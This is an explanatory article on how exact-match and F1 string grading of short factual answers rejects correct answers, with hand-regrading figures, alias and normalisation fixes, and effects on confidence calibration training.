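# When exact-match and F1 grading marks correct answers wrong, and what that does to models trained to state their confidence

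## How do exact match and F1 decide whether an answer is correct?

Exact match and token F1 are two automatic ways of grading short answers to factual questions. A program compares an answer with a stored correct answer and scores how closely the words match. A well-known flaw is that the program can mark a right answer wrong because it uses different words from the stored one. These errors distort measurements of how good a question-answering system is. They also affect training when developers use the same grades to teach a language model how confident to be, because some of the model's right answers are labelled as mistakes.

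Short-form question answering means answering a factual question with a name, a date, a number or a short phrase. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024), a survey of datasets and grading methods, gives "Where was Joe Biden born?" and "What is the capital of California?" as typical questions. Each question in a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) comes with a reference answer, or gold answer, which is the string or list of strings that the grader treats as correct. Lists are useful because many things have more than one name. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) gathered about 95,000 questions with answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites for *TriviaQA*. In a sample of 200, roughly 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. The dataset supplies aliases (other accepted names for the same thing), which researchers still use. For example, *CHORD* (2026),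 a paper on detecting false statements in model output, uses TriviaQA's alias lists as its reference answers.

### Why graders compare strings

The alternative is to have people judge the answers. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations sponsored by the US government, did this in the first large-scale test of question answering on unrestricted topics. Voorhees and Tice (2000) report in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection* that assessors legitimately disagreed about whether some responses answered the question, but comparisons between systems remained stable. Reusing the judgements was a harder problem than disagreement. In document retrieval, each document has an identifier, so an assessor's judgement of it can be reused for any later system that returns it. Answers have no identifiers, so when a new system words an answer in a way no assessor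 has seen, someone or something has to decide whether it is right.

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), avoided much of this problem by restricting what could count as an answer. Paid crowdworkers wrote questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, producing 107,785 question-answer pairs. Every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of text from the paragraph, and the system being tested sees that paragraph. Two correct answers therefore usually share their wording and differ mainly in where they start and stop, so comparing strings is fairly sensible. The paper lists easier grading as a benefit of the design. The development and test sets also include at least two further answers per question, so a system has several references to match.

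Differences in wording still lowered scores, even for people. When Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one crowdworker's answer as the prediction and graded it against the others, humans scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches came from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", rather than disagreement about the answer.

*Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) then used the SQuAD script to grade a task in which the system isn't given a paragraph containing the answer. Its system, DrQA, had to find the answer in all of English Wikipedia, more than five million articles. In this task, called open-domain question answering, the system may draw its answer from a passage that the question's writer never saw. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang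 and Toutanova, 2019) followed DrQA's scripts. It also introduced the open version of Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches, and discarded reference answers of more than five tokens (roughly, words) because long ones tended to resemble snippets of text more than canonical answers. This makes the dataset better suited to string comparison, and it means that the stored answers are nearly always short.

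Earlier systems copied their answers from a passage, but language models compose their own, which makes string matching less reliable. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, call string matching the de facto standard and argue that it fails more often as answers get longer. It has stayed popular largely because it takes little computation, is easy to automate and produces the same result every time. Of the ten short-form datasets that Srivastava and Memon tabulate, six use both exact match and F1. Some recent work uses a language model to judge the answer, but the judge may still be given the stored list. In *Return or Revise?* (2026), it receives the accepted aliases along with the question.

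### Normalisation

A raw comparison of strings would reject "the guns of Navarone" for a capital letter. Graders therefore clean both strings before comparing them, a step known as normalisation. The official script for SQuAD version 1.1, of which Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and code, hosts a copy, does four things in this order:

1. It converts every letter to lower case.
2. It deletes punctuation. The characters vanish without leaving a space, so "s-block" becomes "sblock".
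3. It removes the words "a", "an" and "the".
4. It reduces each run of spaces to a single space and trims the ends.

The script turns "The Guns of Navarone!" into "guns of navarone". It does nothing beyond these steps. It has no table of synonyms or abbreviations and doesn't convert number words to digits, so "seven" and "7" remain different strings.

### Exact match and token F1

Exact match (EM) is the simpler of the two scores. Write x for the normalised answer and r for a normalised reference. Then

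EM(x, r) = 1 if x and r are identical, and 0 otherwise.

Token F1 gives partial credit. The script splits both strings at the spaces and counts the tokens they have in common. Call this number n. A repeated word counts as often as it appears in both strings, and word order makes no difference. Two ratios follow:

precision = n / (number of tokens in x)

recall = n / (number of tokens in r)

Precision falls when the answer contains words that the reference lacks, and recall falls when the answer leaves out words that the reference has. F1 is their harmonic mean:

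F1(x, r) = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the strings share no token, F1 is 0. Otherwise, it equals twice the number of shared tokens divided by the total number of tokens in both strings, so every surplus word lowers the score.

Where a question has several references, the script scores the answer against each one and keeps the best result:

EM(x) = max over all r of EM(x, r), and F1(x) = max over all r of F1(x, r)

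Adding a reference answer can therefore raise a score but never lower it. Finally, the script averages the scores over all questions and multiplies by 100. A question the system left unanswered gets 0 and stays in the average, so it counts the same as a wrong answer.

An example from Kamalloo and colleagues shows the whole procedure at work. The reference is "1995" and the model's answer is "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995". Normalisation leaves the reference as it was and turns the answer into "michael jordan returned to nba in 1995", which has seven tokens. The two strings are not identical, so EM is 0. They share one token, "1995". Precision is 1/7, because one of the answer's seven tokens appears in the reference, and recall is 1/1 = 1, because the answer contains everything in the reference. Then

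F1 = 2 × (1/7) × 1 / (1/7 + 1) = (2/7) / (8/7) = 0.25.

The answer is correct, but it scores 0 on exact match and 0.25 on F1. If the model had replied only "1995", it would have scored 1 on both. More generally, if the reference is a single word that appears once in an answer of L tokens, F1 is 2/(L + 1), so a longer sentence would have had an even lower F1.

F1 can also give a wrong answer a high score. Suppose a question asks when the fiftieth star was added to the United States flag. The reference is "July 4, 1960", and a model answers "July 4, 1959". Two of three tokens match, so the wrong answer gets an F1 of 0.67, well above the 0.25 for the right answer about Michael Jordan. Graders sometimes use an F1 threshold to decide whether an answer is correct, and a threshold of 0.5 would accept the wrong date and reject the correct year. Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Evaluating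 Question Answering Evaluation* that F1 is a reasonable metric for span-based questions in general, but that it may not suit every such dataset, depending on the type of answer.

### False rejections and false acceptances

A false rejection, or false negative, is a correct answer that the grader marks wrong. Exact match makes this error on the Michael Jordan sentence. A false acceptance, or false positive, is a wrong answer that the grader marks correct.

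Exact match can accept wrong answers as well as reject correct ones. The simplest cause is a bad reference. Kamalloo and colleagues found a question about the largest ethnic group in Mexico for which the stored answer was "K'iche", but the correct answer was "Mestizos". A grader using that reference accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one. Normalisation can also cause false acceptances. The SQuAD script deletes decimal points along with other punctuation, so "3.97 degrees" and "39.7 degrees" both become "397 degrees" and count as a match. It deletes minus signs too. These cases are probably uncommon in trivia, where most answers are names.

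Both definitions need a standard of truth that does not depend on the grader, and in practice that standard is human judgement, which is imperfect. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, the two annotators disagreed on 202 of 1,490 answers, mostly where the question was ambiguous, asked for a list or had an answer that depended on the date. A third person settled the disagreements.

### Stated confidence and the need for a grade

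Some models report, along with an answer, how likely they think it is to be correct. This number, the stated confidence, is *q*. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right: of the answers to which it attaches 0.8, about 80% should be correct. A common way to score a single answer is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the grade:

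Brier score = (*q* − grade)², where the grade is 1 or 0

A lower Brier score is better. If a model answers ten questions with 0.8 confidence each and gets eight right, accurate grading shows it to be perfectly calibrated on this small set. Each right answer scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, for an average of 0.16. If a string matcher rejects two of the eight right answers because of their wording, the model's measured accuracy falls to 60% and its average Brier score rises to 0.28. The model then looks overconfident, although neither its answers nor its confidence has changed.

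The Brier score compares the model's stated confidence with a label of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for an incorrect one. A training method that rewards or penalises confidence therefore needs a source other than the model to label each answer. Training involves far more answers than people can read, and comparing each one with a stored reference is an easy way to label them.

Four symbols are enough to describe what the grader does to those labels. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is true, *e* the chance that the grader rejects a true answer, and *f* the chance that it accepts a false one. The chance that the grader accepts an answer, *a*, is then

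*a* = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

The first term is the share of answers that are true and accepted, and the second is the share that are false and accepted. In the example above, *p* is 0.8. The matcher rejected two of the eight true answers and accepted neither of the two false ones, so *e* is 0.25, *f* is 0, and *a* is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If it had also accepted one of the false answers, *f* would be 0.5 and *a* would be 0.7. That is closer to the true figure of 0.8, even though the matcher would have made one more mistake, because accepting a false answer offsets rejecting a true one in the acceptance rate.

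*e* is the share of correct answers that the matcher rejects, which is 25% in the example. It is easy to confuse with the share of rejected answers that were correct, which is 50% in the example because the matcher rejected four answers and two of them were correct. Published studies report figures of both kinds, and the two can differ widely for the same grader on the same answers.

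## How often does string matching reject a correct answer?

Studies in which people regraded answers by hand imply false-rejection rates (*e*) from about 15% to more than 80%. Most of that spread comes from how systems word their answers. Exact match rejects roughly 15% to 30% of correct answers from systems that retrieve a passage and take a short answer from it, and it can reject most correct answers from a language model that replies in full sentences.

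### Twelve systems regraded by hand

In a regrading study that later papers often cite, Kamalloo and colleagues drew 301 questions at random from the 3,610 in the test set of NQ-open, the open version of Natural Questions, and collected answers from 12 systems. Ten were research systems that retrieve passages from Wikipedia and extract or compose an answer from them. The other two used the same OpenAI language model, InstructGPT, to answer from memory. One used a zero-shot prompt, with no examples, and the other used a few-shot prompt, with 64 question-answer pairs from the dataset's training questions.

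Many systems gave identical answers, so there were only 1,490 distinct question-answer pairs to judge. Two of the researchers judged every pair and could check answers with a search engine. They did not know which system produced an answer or whether it was a reference answer. A third person settled their disagreements. The researchers then added every accepted answer to the reference lists and scored the systems again.

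Because the original references stayed on the lists, any answer that had matched one still counted as correct. By this standard exact match makes no false acceptances, so *f* is 0 and the acceptance rate is *a* = *p*(1 − *e*). Rearranging gives

*e* = 1 − *a*/*p*

where *a* is the exact-match score and *p* is the accuracy after hand grading. The last column below applies this formula to the published scores. It is arithmetic and does not appear in the paper.

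| System | Exact match | Graded by hand | Implied *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6% | 71.4% | 82% |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9% | 75.8% | 55% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% | 27% |
| R2-D2 | 52.8% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 22% |

For all ten retrieval systems, including EMDR², R2-D2 and DPR, *e* falls between about 22% and 31%. R2-D2 and zero-shot InstructGPT answered the same share of questions correctly, but R2-D2 scored 52.8% on exact match and InstructGPT scored 12.6%.

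The share of answers rejected by exact match that were in fact correct also varies widely. It is 24% for DPR and 67% for zero-shot InstructGPT.

In the two InstructGPT rows, adding 64 examples raised the exact-match score by 21 points and the hand-graded accuracy by 4. If *e* had stayed at 82%, the gain in accuracy would have raised exact match by less than one point. Nearly all of the exact-match gain therefore came from answers whose format was closer to that of the references. With 301 questions, each percentage has a standard error of up to about 3 points, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain, but the gain in exact match is too large to be noise. Even with the examples, exact match rejected more than half of the model's correct answers.

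### What this does to rankings

Exact match rejected a larger share of correct answers from some systems than from others, so it ranked the systems in the wrong order. It put EMDR² first and few-shot InstructGPT eleventh of the twelve, while hand grading put few-shot InstructGPT first, about 3 points ahead of EMDR². Zero-shot InstructGPT rose from last place under exact match to a tie for fourth under hand grading.

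Kendall's tau measures this kind of agreement. It is the number of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. Kamalloo and colleagues found a tau of 0.23 between exact match and human grading, and 0.37 between F1 and human grading. The twelve systems make 66 pairs. By a count from the published scores, exact match put 39 in the same order as the human graders and 24 in the opposite order, with three ties.

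Most of the reversals involve InstructGPT. Among the ten retrieval systems alone, the same calculation gives a tau of about 0.65. Exact match is thus a passable way to compare systems only when they word their answers similarly.

### Why the 493 answers failed to match

In total, the annotators accepted 493 distinct answers that exact match had rejected. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted them by cause:

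- Half (50.3%) meant the same as a reference. This group includes answers with a word more or less, such as "citizens" for "ordinary citizens" (11.4% of all 493), answers that contained the reference inside a longer explanation (10.1%) and different names for the same thing (9.3%).
- Another 20.6% answered questions that have several right answers, such as a request for an example of a government monopoly in the United States. "The United States Postal Service" is correct, but the reference list left it out.
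- In 15.0%, the answer was more or less specific than the reference. For a question about where the Citrus Bowl is held, both "Camping World Stadium" and "Orlando, Florida" are correct.
- About 14% came from ambiguous questions or incorrect references.

These shares are for all twelve systems pooled, so they may not fit any single one. Zero-shot InstructGPT probably had a larger share of long explanations than the retrieval systems did.

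Much of the list differs from the reference answers in more than wording. The Postal Service, for example, is a different answer from any in the reference list, so a grader that recognised every paraphrase would still reject it. Whether some of these answers count as correct also depends on how generous the human grader is. Someone who asked where a game is held and wanted the stadium might not accept the city.

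The researchers repeated the exercise on CuratedTREC 2002, a set of 444 questions from the old TREC evaluations. Its references are regular expressions, patterns that can each match several spellings or phrasings. They tested seven of the twelve systems, which produced 1,872 distinct answers. Hand grading raised the systems' accuracy by 9.9 points on average, compared with 24 points for the twelve systems on NQ-open. Pattern matching and hand grading ranked the systems in the same order, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. The patterns probably explain part of the smaller increase, but the dataset's compilers had also removed ambiguous and outdated questions, which would reduce false rejections under any grader.

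String matching also skewed a comparison between systems built two decades apart. The best system from the 2002 competition, LCCmain2002, scored 88.1% and beat every modern system under pattern matching. Under hand grading, InstructGPT beat it by 1.9 points zero-shot and 2.9 points few-shot.

### What the automatic judges got wrong

Kamalloo and colleagues also tested three automatic judges on the NQ-open answers: BEM, a small classifier trained on pairs of answers labelled by people, and two language models, InstructGPT and GPT-4. The language models received the question, a reference answer and the candidate answer, and had to decide whether the candidate was correct. All three judges accepted most of the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected. BEM still rejected 217 of them, InstructGPT 149 and GPT-4 137.

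But the judges also accepted some wrong answers. The annotators had rejected 86 of zero-shot InstructGPT's answers, and 47 of those contained claims that the researchers could not trace to any evidence. As a judge, InstructGPT accepted 30 of the 47, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9. InstructGPT therefore accepted at least 30 of the 86 wrong answers, or about 35%. It gave the zero-shot model a score of 77.1%, almost 6 points above the model's hand-graded accuracy, whereas exact match had scored the same model far too low.

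### Earlier regradings

Two earlier studies found lower rates in systems trained on the dataset's own short answers. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) trained T5, a Google language model, to answer Natural Questions from memory, then read 150 answers that exact match had marked wrong. They found that 93 were actually wrong, 20 differed from the reference only in phrasing, 20 were correct but missing from the reference list, and 17 were responses to questions that couldn't be answered without knowing when they were asked or which article they referred to. In one of the phrasing cases, T5 answered "Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew" and the reference was "Kate Mulgrew".

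The 40 correct answers make up 27% of the sampled rejections. The best T5 models scored about 35% on the open version of the dataset. If the sample is typical of the 65% of answers that were rejected, about 17% of all answers were correct but rejected, which makes *e* about one third. Roberts and colleagues estimated that the true score, with the unanswerable questions removed, was 57.8%.

T5 composes its answers from memory, as InstructGPT does, but its *e* is much closer to that of the retrieval systems. This suggests that false rejections depend more on a model's familiarity with the expected format than on whether it composes its answers.

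The second study, *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021), examined a competition for compact question-answering systems. Each question had up to five reference answers. Three human raters judged each prediction from eight leading systems as definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect. "Possibly correct" covered answers that hold under some reading of the question.

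Counting only the definitely correct answers, the top-scoring system on exact match rose from 54.0% to 65.8%. Applying the same formula to all eight systems gives values of *e* between 15% and 24%. If the possibly correct answers count too, the range becomes 29% to 42%. The same predictions therefore yield rates that differ by nearly a factor of two, depending on what people accept as correct. (The formula assumes that the raters accepted every answer that matched a reference. If they rejected some, *e* is higher.)

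A question about who has the most Super Bowl rings shows why the raters needed a middle category. "Who" could mean a player, any person including coaches, or a team. All three raters noticed the ambiguity, but each gave a different rating to "Pittsburgh Steelers", the correct answer if the question is about teams. Pairs of raters agreed 85.7% of the time on the simpler question of whether a prediction was definitely correct.

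Min and colleagues also looked at 50 questions with a definitely correct but unmatched answer. In 60%, the answer meant the same as the reference, in 20% the question referred ambiguously to a person or event, and in 14% the answer was more or less specific. Kamalloo and colleagues later found something close to this with a larger sample. Exact match was more reliable for ranking the systems, as human grading tended to reorder them only when their exact-match scores were within about 1 point. All eight were competition entries designed for the same short answers, so they had less room to differ in style.

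Chen and colleagues judged F1 less harshly in their 2019 study of metrics, based on a different kind of measurement. They set aside predictions that exactly matched a reference and asked two annotators to rate the rest from 1 to 5 for how well they captured the reference's meaning. On ROPES, a dataset of cause-and-effect questions whose answers are spans of text, about 400 of the 500 remaining predictions received the lowest rating. Most of the answers that exact match would reject on ROPES were therefore wrong.

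On ROPES, F1 gave credit to wrong answers. Its questions usually offer two alternatives with overlapping names, such as "tip A" and "tip B". If the reference is "tip B" and the prediction is "tip A", F1 is about 0.67, because normalisation deletes the "A" as an article and leaves "tip", which matches half of the reference. F1 still had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the human ratings, higher than any alternative Chen and colleagues tried on that dataset. The study doesn't report a value of *e*. Its ROPES predictions came from a model that could only copy spans from the passage.

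### Rates for newer models

Current language models write their own answers even when they have a passage to copy from. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on about 1,000 questions from each of four datasets that supply a passage with each question. A ninth model, Qwen 2.5 72B, judged the answers that exact match had rejected. On DROP, a dataset of questions that involve numbers, Llama 3.1 70B scored 34.2% on exact match and 83.3% when the answers the judge accepted were also counted as correct. On Quoref, where most answers are names, its scores were 61.0% and 89.7%.

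If the judge is right, *e* was 59% on DROP and 32% on Quoref for this model. Across the eight models, it ranged from 39% to over 99% on DROP and from 27% to 98% on Quoref. The highest values came from Mistral models that almost never reproduced a reference exactly. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, scored 0.1% on DROP by exact match and 60.6% with the judge. For the models of 2019, supplying the passage largely ensured that correct answers shared the reference's wording, but it no longer does. Exact match also changed how models ranked. On DROP, it put Gemma 2 9B ahead of Llama 3.1 70B, 40.4% to 34.2%, while the judge put Gemma 13 points behind.

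Ho and colleagues checked the judge against 1,288 human labels, one annotator per answer. Its verdicts correlated with the labels at 0.85 on average, compared with 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1 with a threshold of 0.5. The figure for exact match may be too low, because the labelled sample appears to contain unusually many mismatches. None of Llama 3.1 70B's answers in the sample matched a reference exactly, although 61% of its answers on Quoref as a whole did.

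The closest recent figure from human checking comes from *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), a study of model confidence. The study graded answers from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to questions from TriviaQA and NQ-open. Its grader was more forgiving than plain exact match because it compared answers with the alias lists, removed introductory phrases and accepted strings at least 85% similar to a reference. A human check of 1,200 grades still found a missed-match rate of 30.1% and a false-match rate of only 1.3%. Missing aliases caused 57% of the misses, wordy answers caused 32%, and the remaining 11% fell just short of the similarity threshold.

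Cacioli describes missed matches as correct answers scored as incorrect, but does not say whether 30.1% is a share of the correct answers or of the rejected ones. If it is a share of the correct answers, *e* is 30%. If it is a share of the rejected answers, *e* would be about 17% for a model that scored 59% under this grader, as one of the three did on TriviaQA at its lowest randomness setting. Either way, the grader rejected many more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones.

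No one appears to have published a hand regrading of exact match on these trivia datasets for the strongest models of 2025 or 2026. Recent papers still rely on the 2023 study for the size of the problem. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites it as showing that string metrics underestimate the accuracy of modern language models by more than 50%. That is true of one system in the study, zero-shot InstructGPT, which gained 59 points. Few-shot InstructGPT gained 42, and the average over all twelve systems was 24. A model from 2026 might do better or worse than InstructGPT, depending mainly on whether its prompt or training leads it to give only the answer.

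Evidence from related tasks shows that string matching still rejects correct answers from current models. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of 28 models on Australian clinical policy, initially graded free-text answers by exact match. It rejected "2-6" when a model typed the range with a longer dash than the answer key used. The benchmark's developers then rewrote some questions as multiple choice. Failures they had attributed to faulty reasoning fell from 168 to 77, and on one question the share of models answering correctly rose from 0% to 96%. This doesn't isolate false rejections because, as *AusClinBench* acknowledges, choosing from a list can also be easier than producing an answer.

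*What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) reports an audit of more than 36,000 answers that six benchmarks of questions about images had marked wrong. A language-model judge picked out the acceptable answers, and human reviewers confirmed at least 95% of its picks in every category of answer they sampled.

Some graders now use exact match only as a first pass. *LLM Microscope* (2025), a study of how models' internal states relate to correctness, uses GPT-4o to regrade every TriviaQA answer that fails to match. *VisualNeedle* (2026), a visual search benchmark, does the same with a different judge. Its grader rejected only 3 of 793 correct answers, although it accepted 61 wrong ones.

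Strict matching can also work well without a judge when answers follow a fixed format. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), two language-model judges regraded 1,770 results from agents that look up information, and each agreed with the strict string labels about 96% of the time. Most disagreements arose because the matching program could not read the answer line, for instance when the model had put it in bold. Among the 1,515 results it could read, agreement rose to 98.2%, and most of the remaining disagreements were over correct answers written in another form or with extra words.

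## Which rewordings fail, and how far do aliases and better normalisation help?

Aliases and better normalisation recover some, but probably fewer than half, of the correct answers that exact match rejects. In the main study of aliases, adding them raised exact-match scores by 0.7 to 4.8 points, much less than hand grading usually does. Looser rules, such as accepting any response that contains the reference answer, recover more correct answers but also accept more wrong ones.

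The table shows how the SQuAD script handles eight typical rewordings, several of them from studies described below. All eight answers are correct but score 0 on exact match.

| Difference | Reference | Answer | After normalisation | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Timothy Donald Cook | Tim Cook | timothy donald cook / tim cook | 0.40 |
| Possessive | Napoleon's | Napoleon | napoleons / napoleon | 0 |
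| Date order | July 4, 1960 | 4 July 1960 | july 4 1960 / 4 july 1960 | 1.00 |
| Date format | July 4, 1960 | 1960-07-04 | july 4 1960 / 19600704 | 0 |
| Unit | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 50–140 cm / 05–14 m | 0 |
| Detail | August 4, 1961 | 1961 | august 4 1961 / 1961 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrase | no | He never graduated from the university | no / he never graduated from university | 0 |
| Explanation | London, England | One Direction are from London, England | london england / one direction are from london england | 0.50 |

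F1 ignores word order, so the reordered date scores 1. The same date in digits scores 0, because the script deletes the hyphens and leaves a single eight-digit token.

### Names

Small differences in how a name is written can prevent a match. "B. R. Ambedkar" becomes "b r ambedkar", but "B.R. Ambedkar", without the first space, becomes "br ambedkar". These don't match each other or "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar". The script turns "Napoleon's" into "napoleons", which doesn't match "Napoleon". It also keeps accents, so "São Paulo" and "Sao Paulo" count as different answers. A few more lines of code could handle spacing, possessives and accents, but nicknames and former names have to come from a list.

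Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (*What's in a Name?*, 2021) measured how much alias lists help. They looked up each reference answer in Freebase, a large database of facts, and added every alias they found. For TriviaQA, they used the dataset's own Wikipedia aliases. They then graded a system that retrieves Wikipedia passages and copies a short answer from one of them.

They also retrained the system with the aliases. During training, a retrieved passage counts as a good example if it contains an accepted answer, so adding "Tim Cook" as an alias lets the system learn from passages that never mention "Timothy Donald Cook". The table gives exact-match scores for both versions.

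| Dataset | Accepted answers per question, before and after | Original system, original references | Original system, with aliases | Retrained system, original references | Retrained system, with aliases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.7 → 13.0 | 34.9 | 36.4 | 35.8 | 37.2 |
| TriviaQA | 1.0 → 14.0 | 49.9 | 54.7 | 50.0 | 55.9 |
| SQuAD | 1.0 → 5.6 | 18.9 | 19.6 | 18.3 | 18.9 |

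TriviaQA gained the most because nearly all its answers are names of things with Wikipedia articles. Anyone who grades with the dataset's full alias list already has this gain. The gain also depends on where the aliases come from. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, the Wikipedia list added 4.8 points and Freebase added 2.4.

On Natural Questions, the number of accepted answers grew more than sevenfold, but the score rose by only 1.5 points. Hand grading later raised the score of DPR, a similar system, by about 13 points on a sample of the same dataset. The models and samples differ, but the comparison suggests that aliases recover about a tenth of the wrongly rejected answers there. Kamalloo and colleagues similarly found that different names for the same thing caused just under a tenth of false rejections.

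The aliases caused few wrong answers to be accepted. For each dataset, Si and colleagues checked 50 answers that were marked wrong without the aliases and right with them. They judged 48 correct for Natural Questions, 47 for SQuAD and all 50 for TriviaQA. One debatable answer credited a song to the band "Rufus", where the reference answer was "Rufus and Chaka Khan".

Training with the added aliases gave more mixed results. The retrained system improved by 0.9 points on Natural Questions even under the original references, so that gain can't come from looser grading. On SQuAD, retraining lowered the score. When Si and colleagues checked 50 of the added training examples from each dataset, 48 were correct for Natural Questions, 41 for TriviaQA and only 31 for SQuAD. In one SQuAD example, "France" was an alias of "Paris" for a question that asked for a city. In another, "III" was an alias of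 "3" and matched the name of a plant classification system. SQuAD questions also often ask for a particular form of a name. One asks for the nickname of Everton football club, but the alias list supplied "Everton F. C."

A bad alias probably does more harm in this kind of training than in grading. It affects grading only if the model gives it as an answer, but the training procedure searches for it in every retrieved passage.

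Alias lists also go out of date. Si and colleagues give Sun Life Stadium as an example of a successful lookup. Their list has five other names for it, including Joe Robbie Stadium and Dolphins Stadium, but not Hard Rock Stadium, its name since 2016. *CFMatch* (2024), a paper on grading answers with a trained classifier, addresses this by taking current aliases from Wikipedia for both the reference and the model's answer. Users can switch this lookup off because it takes more computation.

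### Numbers, units and dates

The SQuAD script deletes decimal points, so "1.5 million" becomes "15 million", and an answer that is wrong by a factor of ten counts as an exact match. But "1.5 million" doesn't match "1,500,000", which becomes "1500000". The script also deletes the percent sign but keeps the word "percent", so "50%" doesn't match "50 percent".

Dashes cause a less visible problem. Hugging Face's copy of the script deletes only punctuation in ASCII, the basic set of keyboard characters, which includes the hyphen but not the longer dash that printed texts use for ranges. The script turns "50-140 cm" into "50140 cm" but leaves "50–140 cm" unchanged, so two answers giving the same range can fail to match.

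A better program would keep decimal points, treat each number as a quantity and convert units before comparing. It would still need to take the question into account, because half a metre and 50 centimetres are the same length, but only "50 centimetres" answers a question that asks for centimetres.

Rounding is harder to handle with a fixed rule. The usual approach is to accept any number within some percentage of the reference. Rounding 3.97 to 4 changes it by about 0.8%, so the tolerance would need to be around 1% to accept the rounded answer. But that tolerance would also accept any year from 1941 to 1979 for an event in 1960. The tolerance therefore has to depend on whether the number is a measurement, a count or a year.

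A parser that recognises months, days and years can reorder dates, which would fix both date examples in the first table. Some formats would remain ambiguous, such as "04/07/1960", which is 7 April in the United States and 4 July in Britain. No study appears to have measured how many trivia answers a date parser would recover.

### How number normalisation lowered the DROP scores

More normalisation can also cause false rejections. In late 2023, Hugging Face added DROP, the dataset of questions that involve numbers, to its public ranking of language models. Most models scored below 10 out of 100 on F1, including many that did well on the other tests. A user commenting on Hugging Face's *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023) noticed that Mistral 7B correctly answered "10" to the first question but then wrote a new passage. The commenter suggested grading only the text before that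 passage.

A post from December 2023, Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, explains why such answers scored so badly. In one example, the reference is "10" and the model's output is "10", two line breaks and then "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360". The DROP grader handled them as follows:

1. It split both strings at spaces and hyphens. A line break is neither, so "10" and "Passage:" stayed together as one token.
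2. It removed punctuation, including the colon after "Passage".
3. It converted every token that was a number to a standard decimal form. The reference became "10.0", but the combined token was not a number and stayed unchanged.
4. It cleaned up the remaining white space, which finally separated "10" from "passage".

The grader then looked for "10.0" among the words of the answer and found only "10", so F1 was 0. The simpler SQuAD script, which doesn't convert numbers, would have matched "10" and given an F1 of 0.22.

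A second fault came from the rule for when a model should stop writing. The evaluation program ended each output at the first full stop and treated decimal points as full stops, so "12.25" was cut off after "12". None of the five models that Hugging Face and its partner Zeno examined closely got credit for any decimal answer. The same rule lowered the F1 scores of good models that copied the format of the examples in the prompt. After giving the answer, these models started a new line and began writing another question, and everything they wrote before the next full stop counted as part of the answer.

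As a partial repair, Hugging Face cut each stored output at its first line break and recalculated the scores. The new DROP scores agreed well with the models' results on other tests. But cutting the outputs could not restore the missing digits of decimal answers, and Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples. It removed DROP from the ranking instead. The evaluation program followed the official DROP code closely, so other users of that code could have had the same problem with numbers.

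### How well the best rules work

Mathematics graders show how far number rules can go, because developers have put much more work into them than into trivia graders. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives a typical failure. A question asks for a probability, the reference is 448/15625 and the model answers 0.028672. A numerical comparison confirms that the two are equal, but the rule-based grader required a fraction and rejected the decimal. Among 500 answers, the grader rejected 52 correct ones and accepted no wrong ones.

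Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning and counted how many rewrites each of four grading programs accepted. The rates ran from 53.8% to 95.2%. Two of the programs were different settings of the same software library, and they disagreed on about half of the rewrites. In the library's default setting, 93% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, and fixes for these are easy to write. Xin used no model's answers, however. The acceptance rates depend on which rewrites Xin chose, and real models don't produce each kind equally often, so the rates are not estimates of *e*.

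One of the programs accepted numbers within 0.01% of the reference, so it accepted 10,001 for 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every one it judged when the reference was 10,000 or more. It returned no verdict on 12.7% of the correct rewrites and accepted the rest.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, reports that rule-based mathematics graders accept 86% to 93% of correct answers from real models on average. This makes *e* about 7% to 14%. At least 99% of the answers these graders accept are correct.

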